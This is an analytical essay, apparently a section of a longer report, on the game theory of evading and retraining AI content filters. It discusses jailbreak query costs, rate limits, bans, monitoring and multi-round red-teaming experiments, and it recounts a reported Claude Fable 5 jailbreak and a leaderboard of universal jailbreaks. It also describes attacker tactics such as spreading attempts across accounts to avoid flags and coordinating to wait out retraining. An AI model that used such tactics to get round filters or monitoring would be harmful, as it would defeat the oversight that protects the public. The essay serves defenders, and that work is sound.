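An attacker who needs H bits of information and learns ℓ bits on average from each reply must send at least H/ℓ queries (*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, 2025). A verdict of "blocked" or "allowed" conveys one bit on average if the two are equally likely, and less otherwise. If 999 out of 1,000 attempts are blocked, a verdict conveys about 0.011 bits on average, so the attacker needs nearly 90 verdicts to learn one bit.

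Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a different formula for the minimum number of queries:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

where I is the number of bits that a reply conveys about what the attacker wants to know, and ε is the risk of failure he accepts. This can't be right in every case. If a single reply settled a yes-or-no question, I would be 1 and one query would be enough, but with ε at 1% the formula requires almost seven. The part that matters most for a defender, that N falls in proportion as I rises, has better support from their experiments. They ran three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, on seven language models such as GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw the probabilities behind each word needed about 100, and a few dozen were enough for those who saw the model's full reasoning.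 Attacks that didn't adapt to the replies took far more queries.

These experiments tested the models without a separate filter. A plain refusal from a filter probably reveals less than a full answer from a model, so attackers may need more queries against a filter. A developer who names the forbidden category or shows a score in the refusal increases ℓ.

### Limits on probing

Developers can limit how many queries an attacker gets. At 100 queries a day, Lowd and Meek's median search of 261,000 queries would take more than seven years. A search of 1,000 queries would take ten days, and one of a few dozen would take less than a day. A rate limit therefore works well only against attackers who need many queries. It also applies to each account separately, so someone with 100 accounts could finish the seven-year search in less than a month.

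Bans force an attacker to buy more accounts, and identity checks raise the price of each one, so the two measures work best together. If an attacker needs 1,000 blocked attempts to develop a disguise and the developer closes each account after 20 of them, he uses up 50 accounts. At $5 per account, he pays $250. If identity checks raise the price to $500, he pays $25,000. With the checks but no bans, he would pay the $500 only once. These prices are invented, and somebody with access to stolen identities may pay much less. Both measures raise the search cost S in the earlier condition, S/n + W < G. They do nothing against an attacker who can work on a copy of the filter or on a filter with open weights.

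An attacker's experiments also leave traces that a defender can detect. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reports that the attack was difficult to defend against in individual exchanges but set off a relatively large number of flags during its development. The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many exchanges.

Anthropic's latest system flags about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so a user who sends 200 requests would set off 0.1 flags on average. If flags were independent, only about one such user in 6,500 would set off three or more, or about 150 in a million, and an attacker who set off dozens would stand out. But flags aren't independent. A virologist may ask about the same subject all day, and users like this would add many more innocent people to the 150. A developer who banned everyone with three or more flags would lose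 some legitimate customers, so staff would have to review the cases first.

The attacker can respond to monitoring by spreading his attempts over many accounts or by avoiding queries likely to be flagged. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* points out that the queries he avoids may be the most informative. Monitoring can then slow him down even if it never catches him.

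Nobody seems to have published how many queries and accounts an attack on a commercial filter takes with all of these limits in force. Measurements of time are more common. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, but this doesn't show how many accounts an attacker would have lost.

### When the defender guesses wrong

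The defender has to estimate how much the attacker gains and what each disguise costs him. In the example with three features, the attacker gains 12, and lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.5 stops him by raising the cost of evasion from 11 to 13. A defender who thought the gain was only 10 would leave the threshold at 0, believing that was enough. If he thought it was 14, he would expect neither threshold to stop the attacker and would also stay at 0, to avoid the extra false positives. Overestimating and underestimating the gain therefore both let the attacker through in this example.

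In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) prove that even a small error in the assumed costs can make a linear classifier no better than chance. For any two different sets of costs in the family they study, however similar, there are data for which a perfect classifier exists under either set, but every classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs does no better than chance under the true ones. This is a worst case, with data chosen to exploit the error.

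They also analyse a more ordinary case, in which the two classes follow bell curves of equal width. Let m be the distance from the centre of each curve to the midpoint between them, and let e be the error in the defender's estimate of how far people can shift their position, both in standard deviations. Accuracy then falls from Φ(m) to

½ · [Φ(m − e) + Φ(m + e)]

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If m is 2, the classifier is 97.7% accurate when the defender has the right costs, 92.0% accurate when e is 1 and 75.0% accurate when e is 2. A small mistake about costs can make e large, because people can move furthest in the features that cost least to change. Someone willing to spend 1 can change a feature by 100 units if each unit costs 0.01, but only by 50 if it costs 0.02.

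Overestimating how easily people can adapt doesn't reliably help either. A classifier that expects people to change more than they can will reject some who deserve to pass, though this matters less for content filters, because most of their harmless users don't adapt. A developer who overestimates attackers will mainly cause more false positives or, as in the example, give up on a measure that would have worked.

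Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over a range of plausible costs, and they give an efficient way to find it. The range has to include the true costs, but a very wide range also causes problems. In the example, a defender who is sure that the attacker gains between 11.5 and 12.5 chooses the stricter threshold. If the range extends to 14, the worst case is an attacker whom neither threshold stops, so the defender goes back to the threshold of 0.

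### Learning from what attackers do

A defender that doesn't know the attackers' gains and costs can't compute an equilibrium, as *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) points out. It can still deploy a classifier, observe how people respond and improve the classifier over time. An attacker who uses a disguise that costs 11 shows that he expects to gain at least 11 from it, and one who gives up when the cost reaches 13 probably gains less than 13.

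In that model, the defender finds out after each decision whether the person belonged to the harmful class. The developer of a content filter usually isn't told which attacks the filter missed, so it learns mostly from failed attackers, who are likely to be less skilled. Even when the developer discovers a missed attack, the cause may be unclear. *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020) notes that a defender with a poor estimate of costs may be unable to tell whether a mistake came from the classifier or from the estimate. If a disguised request gets through, the filter may be bad at recognising the topic, or the disguise may take much less effort than the developer thought. More training examples on the topic would fix only the first problem.

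Attackers also differ in how easily they can disguise a request. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) studies people whose ability to change their features varies and is hidden from the defender. According to *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), Hardt and colleagues' near-optimal guarantee for separable costs fails when groups have different costs. The defender can then no longer infer a person's original features from the ones they present. An ambiguous question about a toxin might come from an expert who easily disguised a dangerous request, or from a student who barely changed a fairly innocent one.

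In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026) give the defender more information. It knows the possible attacker types and how each would respond to any strategy, but not which type comes next. Before it commits to a strategy, it observes some context, such as the field in which a customer uses the AI model. If an adversary can choose both the contexts and the types without restriction, the defender's regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds, in which case it never really learns. Balcan and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed rule connects contexts to types, and that the defender has a set of candidate rules that includes the right one.

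They then define a measure of difficulty that determines the lowest regret the defender can guarantee. It depends on both the payoffs and the candidate rules, because confusing two types is harmless if the same strategy works well against both. If one filter setting is best against both investment fraud and romance fraud, the developer doesn't need to know which kind it faces. Balcan and colleagues construct a game in which the defender can learn to play optimally even though no method can guarantee a limit on the number of mistakes it makes in predicting the types.

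The assumptions are still hard for a content filter to meet. The defender must learn the attacker's true type after every round, and the list of attacker types must cover every motive and ability an attacker could have. The theory would fit a platform with years of experience with ordinary fraud much better than a developer trying to anticipate the first serious attempt to use its AI to make a biological weapon.

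### Attackers who misjudge their chances

Even a defender with perfect knowledge of gains and costs could predict an attacker wrongly, because people don't always maximise their expected gain. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds three well-known biases into strategic classification: people give losses more weight than equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point, and treat small probabilities as larger than they are.

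A defender who ignores these biases can make two kinds of mistake. Lv and colleagues call it over-defence when the defender guards against changes that people never make and so rejects harmless cases. Under-defence occurs when people change more than a rational person would, in ways the classifier wasn't designed to handle. For example, a nervous attacker who disguises his request far more than necessary might get past a filter trained only on minimal disguises.

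Two of the biases change the earlier condition for deterring an attacker with a ban, c > G · s/(1 − s), where G is his gain from passing, c his loss from a blocked attempt and s his chance of passing. With the values that Lv and colleagues use by default for loss aversion and distorted probabilities, and leaving out the rest of their model, a biased attacker stays away if

c > G · (s/(1 − s))^0.7 / 2.25

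If half of all attempts pass, a potential loss of 44% of G is enough to deter the biased attacker, while deterring a rational one takes a loss equal to G. If only one attempt in 100 passes, the biased attacker is deterred by a loss of about 1.8% of G and the rational one by about 1%. Loss aversion makes the biased attacker easier to deter when his chances are good, but below a success rate of about 6%, he gives so much extra weight to his small chance of success that he becomes harder to deter. Good filters keep success rates in that range, so developers who calculate penalties for rational attackers may set them too low.

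On a spam dataset, a classifier trained for rational behaviour was 83.9% accurate when people behaved rationally and 78.4% accurate when they didn't. A classifier that allowed for the biases was 82.9% and 89.3% accurate in the same two cases. But the people were simulated using the same psychological theory as the second classifier, which gave it a considerable advantage. To learn the strength of the biases from real behaviour, the defender would need examples of people's original inputs, before they changed them. An AI developer rarely sees the request that an attacker would have sent if there had been no filter. Averages from psychology also seem unlikely to describe the few people who spend weeks trying to get help with a weapon, or an organisation that can plan its attempts carefully.

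### Measurements that would decide the question

A developer could measure how much attackers can learn in practice by having testers attack a filter with its usual rate limits, bans and monitoring in place. The developer would report the number of queries, blocked attempts and lost accounts per success, and how many testers gave up. Testers with permission to attack normally risk nothing when an attempt fails, so each blocked attempt should reduce their reward. The developer could also randomly assign testers to see a plain refusal, a refusal with an explanation, or no clear verdict. If all three groups needed about the same number of queries, there would be little reason to withhold explanations from honest users.

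The same tests could check the defender's estimates. The developer would write down beforehand which disguise it expects to be cheapest and how much it should cost, then compare this with what the testers find. Offering some testers $5,000 and others $50,000 would show how much harder people try when they have more to gain, and whether they stop when a rational attacker would. Paid testers may behave differently from criminals, so a developer should also record what real attackers do after a ban, including how many return.

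Successful attacks that go unnoticed are the hardest to measure, but defenders can estimate their number by comparing the results of two independent detection methods. Suppose one method finds 40 successful attacks in a month, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first method found 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If it also found about 40% of all successful attacks, there were about 100 in total, and about 42 escaped both methods. If the two methods tend to miss the same kinds of attack, the true number is higher.

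## Whether repeated retraining settles

When the developer retrains the filter, the attacker is left with knowledge of a filter that is no longer in use. When the attacker then changes tactics, the developer is left with a filter trained on attacks that nobody sends any more. This cycle can continue indefinitely, or it can settle if each round changes less than the one before. Retraining is a permanent expense if the cycle never settles, but mostly an early one if it does. How well the filter works once the cycle settles also matters, because a filter can stop changing and still miss many attacks.

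### Spam words that came back

Dalvi and colleagues ran many rounds of a game between a spam filter and a spammer who could only add words. At the end of each round, the spammer trained his own naive Bayes model on the filter's verdicts, worked out which words would best fool that model, and added them to the original spam. The filter classified the new messages with the adversary-aware method, and those messages and verdicts became the training data for the next model. The adversary-aware filter did better than an ordinary naive Bayes filter in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's utility alternated between two values.

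The cause was a set of words that the spammer kept adding and dropping. The legitimate messages came from a linguistics mailing list, so suppose that "syntax" appears in 10% of them and in 1% of spam. The filter treats the word as a sign of a legitimate message, so the spammer adds it to all the spam. After retraining on that spam, the filter treats the word as a sign of spam, and the spammer switches to other words. Hardly any spam now contains "syntax", so after another retraining the filter treats it as a sign of a legitimate message again.

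The filter forgets old disguises because each new model learns only from the latest round. If it trained on all rounds together, "syntax" would stay suspicious for longer, but not permanently. With one round at 100% and the rest at 1%, the word's average frequency in spam falls to 10% after 11 rounds, the same as in legitimate mail, and it then works as a disguise again. A developer can prevent this by giving old disguises a fixed share of the training data, however old they are. Sangfor, which keeps its old examples, saw little forgetting.

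### A filter that overreacts

Even a filter with a single setting can fail to settle. Suppose its strictness s runs from 0 to 10 and it catches a share s/10 of attacks. Each missed attack costs the developer 1, and false positives cost s²/2 a day. With v attempts a day, the total cost is

v · (1 − s/10) + s²/2

which is lowest at s = v/10. Strictness also puts attackers off, so the number of attempts falls to 100 − 10·b·s, where b measures how strongly they react. A developer who retrains for the traffic that arrived under the last filter therefore chooses

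next s = 10 − b × last s

Starting from 0 with b = 0.5, the strictness goes to 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and approaches 6.67, the value that the formula leaves unchanged. Each round halves the distance to that value, so the strictness is within 0.1 of it after seven rounds. With b = 0.9, the same precision takes 38 rounds, and with b = 1, the strictness alternates between 10 and 0 indefinitely.

At b = 1, a strictness of 10 stops all attempts. The developer then sees no attacks in the new data, concludes that the filter is blocking harmless requests without stopping any attacks, and switches it off, so the attackers return. Once attackers have adapted to each setting, the two settings cost the developer an average of 75 a day, while a strictness held at 5 would cost 37.5. With repeated retraining, the three-feature filter described earlier would alternate between its two thresholds for the same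 reason.

Including older data in retraining can stop the alternation. If the developer trains on data from the last two rounds, the next strictness is 10 minus b times the average of the last two. With b = 1, the strictness goes to 10, 5, 2.5, 6.25, 5.6 and 4.1, and approaches 5. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) supports this more generally, with proofs and experiments in which data from earlier deployments improved convergence.

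### Stable and optimal filters

The theory behind such results is performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the data they are made on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced it with examples such as a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest and so makes them more likely to default. They write D(θ) for the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on an item z. Retraining then means

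next θ = the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over D(last θ)

A model is stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is measured on the data that result from deploying it. In a game with strategic attackers, the optimal model is the defender's Stackelberg equilibrium.

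Three quantities decide whether retraining is sure to settle:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit.
- Smoothness, β, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss. A high γ means a steep-sided bowl, whose lowest point moves little when the data shift.

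Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most

ε · β / γ

If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model. In the strictness example, with attempts counted in tens, β and γ are both 1 and ε is b, so the factor is b. The theorem does not apply when the factor is 1 or more, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in that range where retraining never converges. Retraining can also fail to converge if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, no matter how little the data change in response to the model.

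Retraining can settle even when this condition is not met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants could change three of ten features. Full retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, but did not settle when they reacted strongly. Retraining in small steps also settled when reactions were weak. Even the weakest reactions they tried were above the limit below which the theory guarantees settling.

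A stable filter is not always the best available. With b = 1, the stable strictness is 5 and costs 37.5 a day, but a strictness of 6.67 costs 33.3. Retraining doesn't find the better setting because it treats the number of attempts as fixed, when a stricter filter would deter some attackers. The distance between a stable and an optimal model is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. The two are therefore close when attackers react weakly, but that is also when the defender needs game theory least. When attackers react strongly, the bound is too loose to be of much use.

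A stable filter can still make many mistakes. A later overview of the field, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), points out that the convergence theorem doesn't require a perfect predictor to exist. At the stable strictness of 5, attackers make 50 attempts a day and 25 succeed, and further retraining doesn't change this.

### Who updates faster

In most models of this game the defender leads, because it deploys a filter and attackers respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the side that updates more slowly leads. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write whatever passes it. If the filter instead retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers become the leaders. Their clicks for the week then depend almost entirely on the retrained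 filter, so they should choose the emails that will make the retrained filter most favourable to them.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the speeds differ enough, play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium with the slower side as leader, given fairly well-behaved losses and attackers who learn from experience. They also show that both sides can prefer the attackers to lead. The strictness example shows how this can happen. Let each successful attack earn the attackers 1, and let v attempts cost them v²/200 in total, which produces exactly the reaction b = 1. The daily results are then:

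| How the game runs | Strictness | Attempts | Successful attacks | Developer's cost | Attackers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining alternates | 0 and 10 | 100 and 0 | 50 on average | 75 on average | 25 on average |
| Stable point | 5 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Developer leads | 6.7 | 33 | 11 | 33.3 | 5.6 |
| Attackers lead | 3.3 | 33 | 22 | 27.8 | 16.7 |

When the attackers lead, they limit themselves to 33 attempts because more would provoke a stricter filter. The developer can then be lenient, and both sides do better than when the developer leads. But twice as many attacks succeed, and the developer saves money only because it blocks fewer harmless requests. People harmed by the attacks would be better off if the developer led.

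In a zero-sum game, the defender does at least as well by moving second, after seeing the attacker's choice, as by moving first. If the game has no Nash equilibrium in fixed choices, moving second is strictly better. This favours fast retraining, but it is uncertain by how much. In one set of Zrnic and colleagues' simulations, the order made a clear difference when half or more of the people had a reason to disguise themselves and no difference when only 10% did. Attackers make up far less than 10% of an AI system's users, but a developer who counts a missed attack as 1,000 times worse than a false positive gives a 0.1% share of attackers about as much weight as all other users combined.

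The theory also treats the attackers as one player. A single fraudster who holds back gains almost nothing, because other people's attacks will trigger the retraining anyway. A group with a private jailbreak has much more reason to use it sparingly. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-hailing drivers who log off together to make the algorithm raise fares, then log on again. Attackers who can coordinate could stay quiet until retraining loosens the filter, then attack all at once.

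Whether the developer of an AI filter adapts faster than the attacker depends on the attacker. Sangfor needs about 16 hours to retrain after confirming a threat, while an automated attack can adjust after every reply. A developer facing such an attack should choose each filter with the attacker's best response in mind. If the attackers are fraudsters who buy a jailbreak and use it for weeks, the developer can wait to see the attack and then retrain.

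### Low regret is a different goal

A defender can perform well over many rounds without ever settling. Hutton and colleagues measure performance by regret, the number of mistakes a defender makes beyond those of the best fixed classifier. Up to a constant factor, they bound regret by √(T log n) for T decisions and n candidate classifiers. With a million decisions and 1,000 classifiers, that is about 2,600 extra mistakes, or 0.26% of decisions. They also show that no method can improve on this rate in general.

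The guarantee doesn't require attackers to change gradually, but it assumes that the defender knows every possible disguise for every item, and nobody can list all the ways to reword a request. Without that knowledge, the number of mistakes may have to grow with n instead of its logarithm, according to earlier work that Hutton and colleagues cite. The benchmark is also weak, because every fixed filter may do badly over a year if attackers keep inventing tactics.

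### Which assumptions fit AI filters

The sensitivity condition requires that a small change in the filter produce only a small change in the data. An attacker in the model of Dalvi and colleagues violates this condition, because a slight change in the filter can make him abandon a disguise completely. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples fits this case well if θ is the filter's estimate of the probability that a text in a certain style is harmful. Attackers use the style when the estimate is below ½, so that all such texts are harmful, and avoid it otherwise, so that none are. Retraining makes the estimate alternate between 1 and 0, and no estimate is stable. The best choice is to hold it at ½.

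A large group of independent attackers comes closer to meeting the condition. A thousand fraudsters with different gains and skills will each give up a disguise at a different point, so their combined behaviour changes gradually even though each switches abruptly. This averaging fails if they all use the same published jailbreak, and it never applies to a single attacker such as a state programme.

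Neural filters fail the convexity condition here too. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of change, since two networks with very different parameters can give identical verdicts. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits content filters better, because attackers respond to verdicts. But a small change in verdicts can still cause a large change in attacks, because a filter that blocks only slightly more text may have closed the one gap that all the attackers were using.

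The theory also assumes that a filter produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it. This is probably its least realistic assumption. Attackers remember what worked, so a developer who returns to an old filter will not get the old traffic back. New AI models also change the traffic, because they give more valuable answers and can understand disguised requests that older models couldn't. In the strictness example with b = 0.5, suppose a new model raises the attempts at zero strictness from 100 to 120. The stable strictness rises from 6.67 to 8, and the filter has to converge again. The filter will spend most of its time close to a stable point if it is retrained many times between such changes, but it will keep lagging behind if a new model arrives every few rounds.

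Keeping old attacks in the training data is the easiest condition for a developer to meet. It prevents the cycle that Dalvi and colleagues found, as long as the filter is large enough to learn many disguises at once. It doesn't help against disguises nobody has used yet.

### Experiments with several rounds

Several experiments from 2026 run more than one round of attack and retraining, and their results conflict on whether the process settles. All of them simulate both the attacker and the defender. They differ from self-play before deployment mainly in reporting intermediate results.

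*CoDeL* (2026) reports the most favourable result for the defender. It trains a defence against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Over ten rounds in which both sides learned, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. When only the attacker learned, the rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. The attacker could therefore improve, but the defender improved faster. However, the 3.2% rate may reflect the limits of this particular attacker, and a different one might find attacks that it missed.

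In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), repeated retraining taught the defender to refuse the attacks it was shown but barely helped it against new ones. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes the kind of training involved. In each round, the attacker trains twice, writing 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. The defender, which is the language model itself, then learns to refuse the attacks that worked. The first paper reports that by rounds 8 to 12 the defender got its final training examples entirely right. Yet attacks still succeeded 57% to 65% of the time in the last two rounds, compared with 51% to 67% against a defender that had never been retrained. Each update was very small, about 12 training steps, so more thorough retraining might have done better.

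Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, studied a filter that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes. The attacker and the filter each improve by rewriting a library of plain-language rules, without changing any model's parameters. After four updates on each side, the team tested every attacker version against every filter version. Averaged over all attacker versions, the attack success rate fell from 51.0% against the original filter to 36.5% after one filter update and 32.7% after two, then levelled off. The agent also completed more of its legitimate tasks while under attack. But every attacker update raised the success rate against the filter in use at the time, so the attacker was still finding ways through.

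No attacker version in FORK was the strongest against all the filters, as one would expect if the two sides partly cycle through the same strategies. To try to prevent this, Man and colleagues tabulate every attacker's success rate against every filter, treat the table as a zero-sum game, and solve it for the mix of training opponents that best exposes each side's current weaknesses. In a separate test, attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time after training against this mix and 36.2% after training against only the latest opponent. Each version comes from a single training run, so chance could explain much of that difference. The figures for successive rounds were also measured on the same 65 task pairs used in training.

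In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained a filter in stages and found a similar pattern. Later filters resisted earlier attackers better, and the success rate of attack types left out of training fell from 54% to 26%, but newly developed attacks still got through.

How an experiment defines success can reverse its conclusion. Over the three rounds of *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, but the average rating for how convincing the successful results were fell from 4.79 to 2.83 and then 2.38 out of 5. The success rate alone would suggest that retraining had made the defence worse, even though the content that got through was worth less to the attacker. In the terms of the game, his transformation cost W rose, which a count of successful attacks does not include.

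These results suggest that the first few retrainings often help a lot and that filters can keep what they learn. But none of the experiments shows attackers reaching a point where further effort is no longer worthwhile, and the longest lasted only 12 rounds.

### What a decisive experiment would measure

A decisive experiment would need enough rounds to tell slow convergence from a cycle. In the strictness example, the ratio of each change's size to the previous one's is b, so changes of size 10, 5 and 2.5 indicate that the process is settling, while changes that stay at 10 indicate that it isn't. For a neural filter, researchers could measure each change as the share of a fixed set of texts that the new version classifies differently from the previous one. A ratio that stays clearly below 1 over 20 or 30 rounds would be good evidence of convergence. Several independent runs would show whether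 the ratio is reliable.

They would also have to save every version of the filter and the attacker and test each filter against each attacker, as Man and colleagues did, but on requests that neither side had trained on. If an attack from round 3 fails against the round 5 filter but works again against the round 9 filter, the filter is forgetting. If old attacks keep failing while new ones succeed as often as before, the attackers are finding new weaknesses, and keeping more old data won't help.

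After each retraining, a new attacker should get a fixed budget, such as 100 hours or 10,000 queries, with the developer's usual limits and bans in force. The researchers would measure the attacker's effort as in a single-round test. They would also record the filter's false positive rate, because a filter could appear to improve just by becoming stricter every round. If the effort needed to find an evasion rises and then levels off, the process may have settled at a level of effort that some attackers will still accept. Once the automated attacker stops improving, testing with a new team of humans would show whether the filter is hard to evade or that attacker had only exhausted its own methods.

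Two changes would test the theory directly. The researchers could retrain some filters daily and others monthly against equally quick attackers. If the attackers facing the filters retrained daily have become the leaders, they should hold back. The researchers could also replace the guarded AI model with a more capable one halfway through. If the filter then needs as many rounds to recover as it needed the first time, a developer who releases a new model every few months should plan to start over with each release.

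## Whether evading deployed filters is becoming more expensive

Researchers can't rerun the history of a deployed filter as they can a simulated contest between attacker and filter, and the company keeps most of that history private. Outsiders know about a few incidents, some comparisons between companies, and how long experts needed to break in. Attackers go ahead as long as the cost of evasion, S/n + W, is less than their gain, G, so a higher cost deters them only if the gain doesn't rise just as fast. New models are more capable than old ones, which also makes a successful evasion more valuable.

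### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, while the public got Claude Fable 5, which has much stricter safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic described Fable as about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from general release in April because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic was therefore relying on its safeguards to make a model this capable fit for public use.

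Anthropic gives its account of what happened next in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June, three days after the release, imposed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals inside and outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Over the next two weeks, it reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier against the technique. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable came back on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

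Anthropic claims that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases yield too little detail to help an attacker. It also admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable's users get an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and a notice of the switch.

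The 99% figure is for one known attack after the developer has trained against it. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, similar retraining worked far better against the strategies it targeted than against variants of them, so an attacker who altered the Amazon technique might succeed considerably more than 1% of the time.

Anthropic's main defence is that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It gave the same task to other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the game, an attacker's gain from evading Fable's filter is only what Fable's answer adds to what he could get elsewhere. If Haiku writes the same code, that gain is close to zero, and he has little reason to evade the filter even if doing so is easy.

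But this argument is about what the attacker gained, and the jailbreak also seems to have taken little effort. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic officials told the government that it was relatively simple. It produced something the filter was supposed to block, and the government knew about it within three days of the release. Whether the episode counts against the filter depends on whether the same technique would have worked for something more dangerous. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

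Outsiders have confirmed parts of this account. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both are extraordinarily strong. No test results accompanied that judgement, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes it to Anthropic. The 99% figure and the comparison with weaker models come from Anthropic's own tests. The government was evidently satisfied enough to lift the controls, but that doesn't show what convinced it.

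### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch.

The model of Dalvi and colleagues leads to the same recommendation when a false negative is penalized far more heavily than a false positive. Suppose a correct decision scores 1, a false positive −10 and a false negative −1,000. The filter should then block a request when the odds of harm exceed 11/1,001, a probability of about 1.1%. Almost 99% of the requests just above that threshold are harmless. If the fallback to Opus 4.8 reduces the penalty for a false positive to −1, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

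In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories to explain where the margin lies:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
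| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, though the margin catches some |

The second category shows why a false positive rate can understate the burden on honest users. A professional who tests a client's network with permission is doing nothing wrong, but the filter's rules require blocking him. A false positive rate that counts only departures from those rules would leave him out.

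The margin also makes evasion harder. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 10 and blocks those scoring 4 or more, although only those scoring 7 or more are dangerous. A disguise that lowers the score by 2 gets a request of 5 through, but a dangerous request of 7 only falls to 5, and the filter still blocks it. To get that request through, the attacker must lower its score by more than 3. If the filter blocked only requests scoring 7 or more, any reduction would be enough. Anthropic believes that all the jailbreaks reported for Fable by the end of June let through only requests within the margin.

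That reasoning works for disguises that lower a score a little. A disguise that the filter completely misunderstands could lower a request's score from 9 to 0, and the margin would then make no difference. Anthropic allows for this case, but says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable when the model returned. Anthropic also decides where the margin ends and real danger begins, and the government apparently drew that line somewhere else when it looked at the same output.

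### The same attacks on four models

A company's account of its own filter can't show whether that filter is unusually hard to evade. FAR.AI, the non-profit that had also attacked Anthropic's filters, compared four developers' flagship models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500.

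The attacks had to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical requests that would be harmful whatever the reason for asking, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half were less technical but openly malicious. The team counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, they tried each combination on a few requests first and ran the full set only on the combinations that did well.

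| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert hadn't optimised the combinations for any particular model, yet more than three-quarters were universal against Grok and none were universal against Claude or GPT. For cyberattacks alone, the cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok fell to $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

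Unlike the other two figures, the $14,000 is an estimated minimum that mainly reflects how long the search went on. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations and found nothing that worked. By the usual statistical rule, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or one in 330, and the minimum cost is calculated from that limit. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many combinations and still found nothing, the minimum would be roughly ten times higher, although the filters would be no stronger.

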